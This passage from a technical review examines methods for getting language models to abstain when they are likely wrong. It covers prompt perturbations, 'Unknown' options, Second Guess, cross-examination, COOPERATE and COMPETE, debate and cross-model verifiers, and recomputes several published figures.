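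The main advantage of these prompts is that they need few calls to the model. The true-or-false prompt, the request for more information and "none of the above" each take two calls, and generate and match takes three. Agreement among five answers takes six.

### Typos, shuffled options and examples

A verdict that depends on what the model has learned shouldn't change because of a typo in the question. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, using six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added spaces, introduced small typos, shuffled the options, or put one simple worked example before the question. They compared the system's decisions on these prompts with its decisions on the original prompt.

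One of their measures is the share of questions on which the decision stayed the same. This can be misleading because a method that almost never abstains will nearly always repeat its decision. Their main measure is an overlap score. They divide the number of questions flagged for abstention under both prompts by the number flagged under at least one, calculate the same ratio for released answers, and take the harmonic mean of the two ratios. The table gives both measures for Mistral-7B on MMLU, with the share of unchanged decisions first.

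| Change to the prompt | True or false | More information | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 80%, 0.67 | 92%, 0.74 | 93%, 0.40 |
| Typos | 80%, 0.67 | 92%, 0.72 | 92%, 0.39 |
| Shuffled options | 63%, 0.46 | 89%, 0.62 | 93%, 0.39 |
| One worked example | 66%, 0.49 | 79%, 0.04 | 92%, 0.26 |

"None of the above" looks stable on the first measure only because the model seldom picked it. When the options were shuffled, the model picked it under both prompts for only a quarter of the questions where it picked it under at least one.

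Typos reversed one in five of the model's true-or-false verdicts, and shuffling the options reversed 37%. The second figure is not far from the 50% expected if the verdicts were unrelated, since the model accepted about half of its answers each time. But some of the reversals after shuffling may be justified, because shuffling also changed the answers. When the model accepted its answer both before and after shuffling, the two answers were the same only 53% of the time, compared with 91% for typos. The typo result is therefore better evidence that the verdicts themselves are unstable.

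The worked example had the largest effect. It was meant only to show the format, but it used a simple question for which the model needed no more information. Mistral-7B then mostly answered "No" as well, so the method rarely led it to abstain. The method's overlap score fell to 0.04, and its abstain F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.02.

Standard scores do not always reflect this instability. The abstain F1 of the true-or-false prompt was 0.50 with the original wording, 0.50 on average after the minor changes and 0.48 with the worked example. The system abstained on different questions each time, but with about the same success.

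Different prompts also gave conflicting verdicts. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's true-or-false verdicts agreed with its requests for more information on 49% of questions and with its choices of "none of the above" on 50%. For a Llama model ten times larger, the figures were 52% and 54%, but its requests for more information agreed with its choices of "none of the above" on 94%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last two methods rely on similar signals, but two methods that rarely lead to abstention will agree on most questions anyway.

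The lowest reported agreement, 7%, is between stated confidence and "none of the above" for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. The threshold probably caused this. Some thresholds chosen for stated confidence were as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly every answer, while "none of the above" accepted nearly every answer.

### Offering "Unknown" as an option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models permission to abstain by adding "Unknown" to the answer options. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, all of which had a definite answer, and on 2,000 four-option questions.

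On the logic questions, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When Ling and colleagues asked the "Unknown" questions again without that option, the models got 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could solve about a third of these questions if they guessed on the rest.

The wording of the extra option hardly mattered. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had about the same effect, and replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of the extra option triggers abstention, and that models may have learned to imitate the form of abstaining without expressing real uncertainty.

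The choice of "Unknown" was still informative. The models chose it for 85.1% of the questions in a separate group where it was the correct answer. On the questions with a definite answer, the published averages imply that about 91% of the answers they gave were right, compared with 79% when they had to answer every question. The option therefore worked as an abstention signal, but it also removed many right answers.

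It is also unclear whether the models were doubting their own ability. In logic, a statement can be true, false or impossible to settle from the premises, and a third option next to "True" and "False" suggests the last of these. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed it to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, because the models could often answer when the option was removed. But the models would be expected to give the same explanation if they had made a mistake in logic and concluded that the premises didn't settle the matter.

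On the four-option questions, by contrast, the models rarely chose "Unknown", even when they were often wrong, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, GPT-5.4-nano got about half of the questions wrong but chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of them. Models given the same permission to abstain can therefore abstain too much on one type of question and too little on another.

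### Second Guess

In *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), the model answers a four-option question, then answers it again with "I don't know" inserted as an option at a random position. The system gives the answer if the two match and abstains if they differ, even if the new answer isn't "I don't know".

They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four sets, without letting the models reason before answering. Adding up their results for all 1,600 answers gives:

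| First answer | Kept | Changed to another option | Changed to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 807 | 138 | 11 |
| Wrong (644) | 322 | 301 | 21 |

The rule withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. It separated right from wrong answers much better than the true-or-false prompt did in Feng and colleagues' tests, although the models and questions differed. The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times, so a system that relied solely on giving them that option would have withheld 2% of the answers.

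Second Guess compares a model's answers to two slightly different prompts, and nearly all of the signal comes from models switching between ordinary options. That makes it closer to sampled agreement than to reflection. Inserting the "I don't know" option also changes the letters of some other options, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests, shuffling the options often changed the model's answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test a version that only moved the options, so it is unclear whether "I don't know" contributes anything.

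Their main measure, composite risk, counts wrong answers given and right answers withheld, so it equals one minus abstain accuracy. They report that Second Guess reduced it by 10.81 percentage points and asking the model to verify its answer reduced it by 7.69. But the verification figures appear to leave out the right answers withheld. For example, Llama initially got 80 CommonsenseQA questions right, and verification seems to have kept only 58 of those answers, yet the reported composite risk counts only the 9 wrong answers given. If the withheld right answers are included, verification reduces composite risk by about 2 points on average, so Second Guess has a larger lead than the paper claims.

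Verification also seems to have failed for one fine-tuned model. After training on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen released no wrong answers, although 58 of its 100 original answers were wrong. It probably rejected almost every answer. This case accounts for nearly all of the average improvement reported for verification on fine-tuned models.

Second Guess is most useful when the model is often wrong. At the average rates above, it withholds as many right answers as wrong ones once the model's accuracy reaches about 76%. The individual results roughly fit this. Composite risk fell by 26 points for Llama on SuperGPQA, where its accuracy was 32%, but didn't improve for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 86%.

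None of these four studies tested asking "Are you sure?", but the 149 right answers that changed are relevant to it. The models abandoned those answers although nothing in the second prompt suggested they were wrong. "Are you sure?" does suggest that, so it could plausibly make models abandon more right answers.

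## Other models as questioners, reviewers and challengers

A model that judges its own answer relies on the same training that produced the answer, so it will usually accept a false date that it has learned firmly. A system can instead test the answer by having another model, or another copy of the same model in a different role, question it, review it or argue for a different one. Comparing independent answers from several models is a separate method, because those models never see each other's text.

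### Cross-examination

In court, a lawyer who doubts a witness asks about related facts and looks for a contradiction. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, applied this to language models. The model that made the claim is the examinee. The examiner is a model whose prompt contains the claim and an instruction to check it by asking questions. The examination then has three stages:

1. The examiner writes its first questions, and the examinee answers them.
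2. The system asks the examiner whether it has follow-up questions. If so, the examinee answers those as well. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions or the examination reaches five turns.
3. The examiner rules that the claim is "correct" or "incorrect". Any other ending counts as a rejection.

The examiner treats a contradiction between the claim and the examinee's later statements as a sign of error. It can detect a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

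In the paper's main example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and whether other gods are. The examinee now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asks for more information about Hymenaeus, and the examinee replies that he is considered the god of marriage. The examiner then rules that the original claim is incorrect.

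The question that exposed this error only reworded the original question, so a few repeated samples might have exposed it too. When Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, they found a rewording of the original question in about 60% of them. But examiners also generated questions that resampling does not include. For example, one question used to check a claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town* was whether he is known for directing films. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75% of its examinations, and GPT-3 did so in about 10%.

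The main experiment used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, LAMA and PopQA. LAMA and PopQA consist of database facts rewritten as sentences or questions. The table gives results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as both examiner and examinee. Each cell gives precision (the share of rejected claims that were wrong), recall (the share of wrong claims rejected) and F1, all in percent. The last column gives the scores for a system that rejects every claim, which follow from ChatGPT's error rate on each set.

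| Questions | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" allowed | One examination | Majority of three examinations | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 82.3 / 25.2 / 38.6 | 49.1 / 52.4 / 50.7 | 85.1 / 70.7 / 77.2 | 86.6 / 75.8 / 80.8 | 19.1 / 100 / 32.1 |
| TriviaQA | 79.9 / 17.9 / 29.2 | 48.7 / 66.5 / 56.2 | 82.8 / 71.6 / 76.8 | 84.5 / 80.8 / 82.6 | 22.8 / 100 / 37.1 |
| Natural Questions | 85.2 / 29.1 / 43.3 | 62.5 / 60.7 / 61.6 | 74.5 / 74.9 / 74.7 | 82.3 / 76.1 / 79.1 | 46.7 / 100 / 63.7 |
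| PopQA | 78.4 / 35.7 / 49.1 | 70.0 / 61.1 / 65.2 | 83.6 / 77.1 / 80.2 | 87.0 / 84.0 / 85.4 | 54.4 / 100 / 70.5 |

Three of the F1 values differ from the published ones, which don't match the published precision and recall. The largest difference is for "Are you sure?" on PopQA, where the paper reports 63.9.

When asked "Are you sure?", ChatGPT almost always stood by its claim. On TriviaQA, it withdrew 18% of its wrong claims and only about 1% of its right ones. With a prompt that allowed it to answer "I don't know", it withheld 67% of the wrong claims but also about 21% of the right ones. On Natural Questions and PopQA, that prompt's F1 was lower than the F1 from rejecting every claim.

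Cross-examination separated right claims from wrong ones much better. A majority vote over three examinations rejected 81% of ChatGPT's wrong claims on TriviaQA and about 4% of its right ones. On PopQA, it rejected 84% of the wrong claims and 15% of the right ones, which raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 46% to 82%. Cohen and colleagues could read token probabilities in only one self-examination, that of GPT-3, and cross-examination did better than those too. On TriviaQA, cross-examination had an F1 of 77.2, compared with 53.9 for a threshold on the probability of the answer, even though they had tuned that threshold on labelled questions.

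Cohen and colleagues did not compare cross-examination with sampled agreement. A cross-examination needs at least as many model calls as sampling ten answers, and much of the questioning asks the same thing again. The results show that cross-examination beats a single question about the claim, but not that it beats counting matching answers.

### Where the gain comes from

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3. But 78.0 is the score for a majority of three examinations, and a single full examination scored 68.5. If the team ran the version without follow-up questions only once per claim, those questions added 0.2 points on Natural Questions and at most 3.9 on any set. Most of the apparent gain would then come from repeating the examination. ChatGPT's figures fit this reading,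 since follow-up questions added between 1.3 and 2.8 points to a single examination, while repeating it added between 3.6 and 5.8.

The results also depend on how inconclusive examinations are counted. ChatGPT failed to reach a clear ruling in 14.8% of its examinations of itself, and all of those counted as rejections. The published precision and recall imply that a single examination rejected about a third of all claims. If both figures cover the same examinations, more than two fifths of the rejections were inconclusive examinations rather than rulings of "incorrect". An examiner's failure to decide may still be useful evidence that a claim is doubtful, but a model that always gives a clear ruling might produce quite different results.

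In two of the three pairings, the examiner and examinee were the same model with different prompts. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because any gain must come from the questioning and not from extra knowledge. It also means most of their evidence concerns a model questioning itself.

The third pairing, with ChatGPT examining the much weaker LLaMA-7B, tests whether a more knowledgeable examiner helps. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT had answered 77% of the questions correctly and LLaMA 48%. Yet a majority vote over three examinations rejected 77% of LLaMA's wrong claims and about 20% of its right ones, a worse separation than when ChatGPT examined itself. On PopQA, it rejected 77% of the wrong claims and about 31% of the right ones. LLaMA was wrong so often on PopQA that rejecting every claim would have scored an F1 of 85.8, higher than the 82.5 ChatGPT achieved as examiner.

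A likely reason is that the evidence still comes from the examinee. A weak model gives poor answers to background questions even when its original claim is right, and each poor answer can look like a contradiction. This also happened with GPT-3, which correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003 but answered Sporting CP when the examiner asked which club he had joined that year. When asked for proof, GPT-3 cited official documents from Sporting, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

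The opposite failure, accepting a false claim, can occur when the examinee's errors fit together. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner, a description that fits a cube. It also gave the correct numbers of faces (eight) and edges (twelve). By Euler's formula, corners minus edges plus faces must equal two for a solid of this kind. ChatGPT's numbers give four, but the examiner accepted the claim despite this contradiction. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, the examinee had given at least one wrong supporting answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

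They also asked the models to write deliberately false claims, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica", and tested those. ChatGPT examined each claim three times, and the majority verdict rejected 87% to 99% of them, depending on the question set, compared with 76% to 84% of ChatGPT's own mistakes. A model that can produce a falsehood on request has usually learned something that contradicts it, so deliberate falsehoods are an easier test than real errors.

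### Reviews and a judge

In Feng and colleagues' COOPERATE method, the other models write reviews instead of questions. After the model answers a question, several reviewers write feedback on whether the answer is correct. A judge then reads the question, answer and feedback and chooses "True" or "False". The system abstains if the judge chooses "False". In the paper's notation, the judge is the model that gave the answer.

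In the "others" version, each of the other models reviews the answer. In the "self" version, the answering model writes all the reviews itself. It first writes three passages of background knowledge, on facts, common sense and mathematics, and then reviews the answer once with each passage in its prompt.

A published example shows that a review can be useful even if the reviewer doesn't know the right answer. A model was asked how much a company owes for utilities at the end of June, and it chose $7,000. Two reviews correctly rejected this answer, but both made the same mistake of counting only the $6,000 bill for mid-May to mid-June. Half of an $8,000 bill for the thirty days from 16 June was also owed by the end of the month, so the right answer was $10,000.

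On MMLU, the judge followed the majority of the reviews 84.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues read ten of the exceptions and found that the minority review had contributed new information in eight. This is a reason to have a judge read the reviews instead of counting them, but new information isn't always correct, and ten cases are too few to show that the judge does better than a majority vote.

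The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that each version withheld on MMLU, calculated from the published scores.

| Answering model | Reviews from | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | itself | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | other models | 22% | 65% |
| LLaMA2-70B | itself | 33% | 37% |
| LLaMA2-70B | other models | 20% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | itself | 24% | 65% |
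| ChatGPT | other models | 28% | 52% |

Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models, gained most from reviews by other models. These reviews caught the same share of its errors as its own reviews did, but led to less than half as many right answers being withheld. LLaMA2-70B's own reviews barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and reviews by other models caught more of its errors while withholding fewer right answers. For ChatGPT, the strongest model, reviews by the other models were worse than its own.

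This pattern supports the premise that a reviewer helps by knowing more. If a reviewer only had to make different mistakes, outside reviews should have helped ChatGPT too, since the other two models presumably make some different mistakes. The results on the other question sets are less consistent. On Knowledge Crosswords, outside reviews gave ChatGPT a much lower abstain accuracy than its own reviews did (0.509 against 0.646), and on HellaSwag the two were about the same (0.676 against 0.670). Outside reviews improved the abstain accuracy of the two weaker models in six of eight comparisons.

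Outside information can also mislead a judge. *CausalAbstain* (2025) studies a related method in which a model writes feedback in several languages. It reports that relying on the feedback alone could lower ChatGPT's performance by up to 2.3%, and suggests that some of the feedback introduces bias.

### Arguing for another answer

COMPETE, Feng and colleagues' other method, tests whether the model keeps its answer under pressure:

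1. The model answers the question.
2. The system picks an alternative answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is an option that the model did not choose.
3. Another model writes a passage about the alternative, intended to support it.
4. The original model answers the question again with this passage in its prompt.

The system does this for three alternatives and abstains if the answer changes in most cases. Feng and colleagues reason that a model that switches answers when given a conflicting passage had little confidence in its first answer.

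In a comparison with eleven other methods on three models and four question sets, COOPERATE or COMPETE had the highest reliable accuracy in 9 of the 12 combinations. One of the winning figures looks wrong, although this doesn't change the count. On the propaganda task, ChatGPT's scores with outside reviews imply that it would have answered about 67% of the questions correctly without abstaining, while its scores with COMPETE or its own reviews imply about 37%.

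More seriously, reliable accuracy doesn't penalize a method for withholding correct answers. For ChatGPT on MMLU, COMPETE had higher reliable accuracy than a threshold on agreement among five answers (0.947 against 0.766) but lower abstain accuracy (0.602 against 0.743). The table gives the shares behind these COMPETE scores.

| Questions | Questions answered | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
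|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34% | 54% | 94% |
| HellaSwag | 20% | 73% | 96% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 4.5% | 93% | 99% |

An abstention rule based on agreement among five answers withheld about 10% of ChatGPT's right answers on MMLU and 42% of its wrong ones. The rule's threshold was never meant to make it as strict as COMPETE, and the published figures don't include a comparison of the two at matched coverage.

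COMPETE's caution also helped it in a test where the right behaviour was always to abstain. The questions were either ambiguous or about elections held after the models' training data ended, and COMPETE abstained more often on average than any other method. But a method that withholds more than half of a model's right answers on ordinary questions will do well on any test where abstaining is always correct.

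### Ignorance or suggestibility

The figures for right answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that gives way doesn't know the answer. ChatGPT withheld 54% of its right answers on MMLU. If each of the three passages affected it independently and a majority decided the outcome, a single opposing passage would have overturned a right answer about 53% of the time and a wrong answer about 85% of the time. On Knowledge Crosswords, the figures are about 84% and 93%, so a passage arguing for a false alternative usually succeeded whether or not the model had been right. ChatGPT may have guessed some of its right answers, but it's unlikely to have guessed this many.

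The prompt itself encourages the model to change its answer. It instructs the model to answer "with the following knowledge", although it adds "feel free to ignore irrelevant or wrong information". A model trained to follow instructions may use the passage because the prompt presents it as knowledge. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's findings on suggestibility are consistent with this explanation.

COMPETE's design also means that a changed answer rarely shows that the model has recognized the correct one. If the model's first choice on a four-option question is wrong, only one of the three remaining options is right. If each of the three passages supports a different remaining option, a model that changed its answer only after reading the correct passage would change it once. The system would then release the error, because it abstains only when the answer changes after a majority of the passages.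 It withholds the error only if the model changes its answer after at least one passage for another wrong option. If the system instead picks the options at random and can repeat them, two or more of the three passages support the right answer only 26% of the time.

COMPETE therefore mostly measures how easily false passages sway a model. This can still be a useful signal, because the passages swayed ChatGPT more easily when its first answer was wrong. But the difference varies with the questions and almost disappears on the hardest set.

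A system could withhold fewer right answers by abstaining only when all three passages change the model's answer. If the passages acted independently, this rule would withhold about 15% of ChatGPT's right answers on MMLU and 61% of its wrong ones. Both figures would be higher if some answers are easier to change than others, which seems likely. Feng and colleagues did not report results for this rule.

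The wording of the challenge may matter too. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, three minor paraphrases of the COMPETE prompts gave reliable accuracies of 0.655, 0.672 and 0.698, compared with 0.735 for the original wording. Abstain accuracy fell from 0.640 to between 0.577 and 0.623. Every paraphrase of COOPERATE also did worse than its original on both measures. The main reported scores may therefore be somewhat optimistic, although Feng and colleagues describe the methods as relatively robust to such changes.

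### The number of calls

Interaction between models takes more model calls than asking a single follow-up question. The table lists the number of calls per question, including the one that produces the original answer.

| Method | Calls per question |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" or a true-or-false prompt | 2 |
| Agreement among five answers | 6 |
| COOPERATE, reviews from other models | 2 plus one per reviewer |
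| COOPERATE, reviews from the same model | 8 |
| COMPETE, three alternatives | 7 for multiple choice, 10 for open questions |
| One cross-examination | about 11 to 15 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | about 30 to 42 |

Feng and colleagues list COMPETE as needing two calls plus one for each other model. But with three alternatives, the procedure they describe needs three passages and three new answers besides the original answer. On open questions, the model must also propose each alternative. The cross-examination figures are estimates based on ChatGPT's averages of seven questions and 1.9 rounds of follow-up. The lower end is for an examinee that answers each batch of questions in one call, and the upper end is for one call per question.

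Feng and colleagues suggest that a few small models could supervise a much larger one, because their reviews would add little to its running cost. Their results give only weak support for this. ChatGPT was the strongest model in the study, and on MMLU, using the other models' reviews instead of its own meant withholding more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Small reviewers may still be worthwhile if their reviews cost almost nothing, but the best evidence for outside reviews comes from weak models with stronger reviewers, where a user could ask the stronger model the original question instead.

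The two methods also have no threshold to set, so they need no held-out data. Feng and colleagues therefore expect them to carry over better to new subjects.

### A test on newer models

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, tested COOPERATE and COMPETE on four newer open models and nine question sets, three of which include questions with no answer. As they describe it, one model plays every role, so it writes its own reviews or argues against its own answer. The table gives abstain accuracy over all nine sets. The token-probability method used a threshold chosen on labelled questions.

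| Model | Token probabilities | True-or-false prompt | COOPERATE | COMPETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.484 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.538 | 0.560 | 0.512 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.603 | 0.591 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.611 | 0.648 |

COOPERATE averaged 0.558 across the models, the same as token probabilities and almost the same as a simple true-or-false prompt (0.555), so its extra calls brought no visible benefit. COMPETE averaged 0.576, with a clear gain for Qwen and an equally large loss for the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step. The loss can't be a general effect of such training, because gpt-oss-120b also reasons before answering and COMPETE was the best of these methods for it.

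COMPETE also did not repeat the very high reliable accuracy it gave ChatGPT on MMLU. Its reliable accuracy was 0.594 for Qwen, 0.784 for the DeepSeek model and 0.805 for gpt-oss-120b, and token probabilities did better for all three. COMPETE led only for phi-4, by 0.565 to 0.545.

These numbers may be unreliable. Gourabathina and colleagues used both methods as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them. Their method reconstructs the question from the model's reasoning and abstains if it differs from the original question. The results for phi-4 are also surprisingly poor. Only 40% to 57% of its answers on MMLU were right under the five baseline methods, even after abstention, whereas the older ChatGPT answered about 70% correctly without abstaining in Feng and colleagues' study. This may point to a problem in the set-up, such as how the system extracted answers from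 phi-4's text.

Adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered abstain accuracy from 0.558 to 0.542 for COOPERATE and from 0.576 to 0.552 for COMPETE. Every other baseline also got worse. Longer reasoning is a common way to improve models' answers, but it didn't help them detect their mistakes in this experiment.

### Debate

In a debate, every model can change its answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model wrote a probability for every option. In each of three further rounds, it read a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities and then wrote new probabilities. The debate takes twelve calls per question.

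Many debate systems stop once the models agree, then return the agreed answer. On questions where the models initially disagreed, 23.9% of the debates ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. These debates made it harder for a system to decide when to abstain, because they removed the disagreement that had been a reason to withhold the answer.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarizes a theory of debate by Choi and colleagues in which each model updates its beliefs after seeing the others' answers. If a model's belief starts out equal to the average of its neighbours' beliefs, a round of debate does not change its expected chance of answering correctly. Debate can then make the models' answers more alike without making them more accurate on average. The same paper describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat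 a majority vote under different assumptions. The effect of a debate therefore depends on whether the models bring in useful information or only react to each other's opinions.

Some debates fix the positions in advance. The prompts in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assign two models to opposite sides of a dispute over a response, and a judge decides after reading their arguments. Because each debater would have defended the other side if prompted to, its support for an answer is not evidence of its confidence, and any signal has to come from the judge's decision.

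Wang and colleagues use agreement among three models but don't treat it as sufficient for answering. Their system averages the probabilities the models write for each option and uses a held-out set to choose a cut-off that the right option passes at least 95% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option above the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it refers the question to a person.

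Suppose the cut-off is 0.10 and all three models favour option B, which has an average probability of 0.75, while option D averages 0.15. A system that stops once the models agree would answer B. Wang and colleagues' system would keep both B and D, so it would abstain. Models that agree on the best answer may still express some doubt in the probabilities they write, and the system uses those probabilities.

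At the end of the debate, the models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. This rule flagged 81.9% of them, so about 106 errors would still have reached the user. The 81.9% does not measure how many right answers the system withheld, and flagging every question would have caught all 586 errors. On questions the system settled before the last round, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 96.8%, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the selection of easier cases, not to better reasoning.

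The method guarantees that the right option is among those kept at least 95% of the time, provided new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't guarantee that 95% of the single answers are right. The guarantee also applies only if the system fixes the number of rounds in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

A simple threshold on the highest average probability, or on the entropy of the averages, caught about as many of the errors the models agreed on as the elaborate procedure did. The elaborate procedure is therefore mainly useful to someone who wants the formal guarantee or a short list of options for a person to check. For abstention alone, a system could use the simple threshold and also record the models' first answers, before any of them has read the others' answers.

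## Agreement between different models and the errors they share

Cross-model agreement is the degree to which different models' answers match when each answers the same question without seeing the others' output. Answering separately prevents one model's mistake from spreading to another, as it can in a debate. The models may still make the same mistakes, because they may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training text.

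A second model can expose errors that resampling misses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten answers to the question about "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". When Xue and colleagues put the same question to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, generally the weaker model, all ten answers correctly named Chris Rea.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Xue and colleagues call the model under test the target and the second model the verifier. They draw *k* answers from each, *a₁* to *aₖ* from the target and *b₁* to *bₖ* from the verifier, and an entailment model estimates how far each target answer implies each verifier answer. These estimates form the cross-entailment matrix. The cross-distance is one minus their average:

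*D*(cross) = 1 − (1/*k*²) Σ *E*(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*).

This formula is the same as the one for the mean pairwise distance within one model (the self-distance), except that every pair contains one answer from each model. In the Elkie Brooks case, only one of the target's answers, "Chris Rea", matches the verifier's answers. That makes 10 matching pairs out of 100, so an ideal entailment model would give a cross-distance of 0.90. The published cross-distance is 0.922, while the self-distance is only 0.183.

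If Llama had named Chris Rea nine times and Elkie Brooks once, the cross-distance would have fallen to about 0.10, while the self-distance would hardly have changed. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about which answer is right, which the target's own samples do not. If the verifier were always right, one minus the cross-distance would be the chance that a sampled answer from the target is right. With a real verifier, a high cross-distance may also mean that the verifier is wrong.

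The combined score is a weighted average of the two distances:

(1 − *λ*) × *D*(self) + *λ* × *D*(cross).

The weight *λ* ranges from 0, where the verifier has no influence, to 1, where the target's agreement with itself has none. With *λ* = 0.5, the Elkie Brooks answers score about 0.55, whereas an answer that both models give every time scores 0. Adding the verifier's answers raised the ceiling that Xue and colleagues had estimated for self-agreement, even when the verifier was weaker than the target. The combined score came very close to the new ceiling when *λ* was well chosen, but choosing it well requires labelled questions.

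Xue and colleagues credit the idea of checking one model's answers against another's to SAC3, a 2023 method that also rewords the question. They note that this rewording could be added to their own method. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that instead measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model. This requires token probabilities only from the second model, so it could suit a user who has black-box access to the first and can run an open model as the second.

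### Calling the verifier only in doubtful cases

A large verifier can cost far more than the model it checks. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the verifier 70 billion, checking every question adds about ten times the computation of self-agreement. Xue and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage procedure:

1. Draw ten answers from the target and compute the self-distance. If it is below a lower threshold, give the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, abstain.
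2. If it lies between the two, draw ten answers from the verifier and compute the cross-distance. Give the answer if the cross-distance is below a third threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The user decides what share of questions should reach the second stage, and labelled questions determine the thresholds.

The tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each served as the target with each of the other four as verifier, giving 20 pairs. The questions came from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives results with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier, averaged over the targets. The last three columns show the share of questions on which the system had to call the verifier to reach a given fraction of the maximum AUROC gain.

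| Questions | Maximum gain in AUROC | Calls for 70% of the gain | Calls for 90% | Calls for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

Consulting the verifier brings a substantial gain, but keeping 95% of that gain removes only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. Even with 28% fewer calls, a verifier ten times the target model's size adds about seven times the original compute. A verifier that needs less compute may save more. Mixtral-8x7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, gave the best results with very little compute.

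More calls to the verifier always helped when it was stronger than the target, but with a weaker verifier, such as Llama-2-13b checking Llama-3-70B, performance rose at first and then fell. The decline is probably due to the design of the second stage, which uses only the cross-distance. Sending every question there replaces the strong model's self-agreement with a comparison to a weak model. Even so, a weak verifier with the best number of calls outperformed self-agreement alone in every pairing.

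### Confident answers that skip the check

The procedure misses consistent errors because their self-distance is close to zero, and the system releases such answers without consulting the verifier. With a lower threshold of 0.2, it would have released "Elkie Brooks" too. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that an answer with a very low self-distance is likely, but not certain, to be right.

In Arana and colleagues' counts, the samples disagreed on 99 answers, of which 38 were right, and were unanimous on 421, of which 40 were wrong. A system can withhold the 99 without a verifier, so using one on them mainly raises coverage by recovering the 38 correct answers. A verifier can catch the 40 errors only if it checks all 421 unanimous answers. Which use is worth more depends on how much the user minds a wrong answer compared with a missing one. The two-stage procedure could check the unanimous answers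 if its lower threshold were zero, because the checks would then start with the most confident answers.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a paper at the ICLR conference, designed a signal for these confident errors. They compare the similarity between models with the similarity within one model, using three quantities:

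- Aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of a set of models.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty, or how much more the model agrees with itself than with the others.

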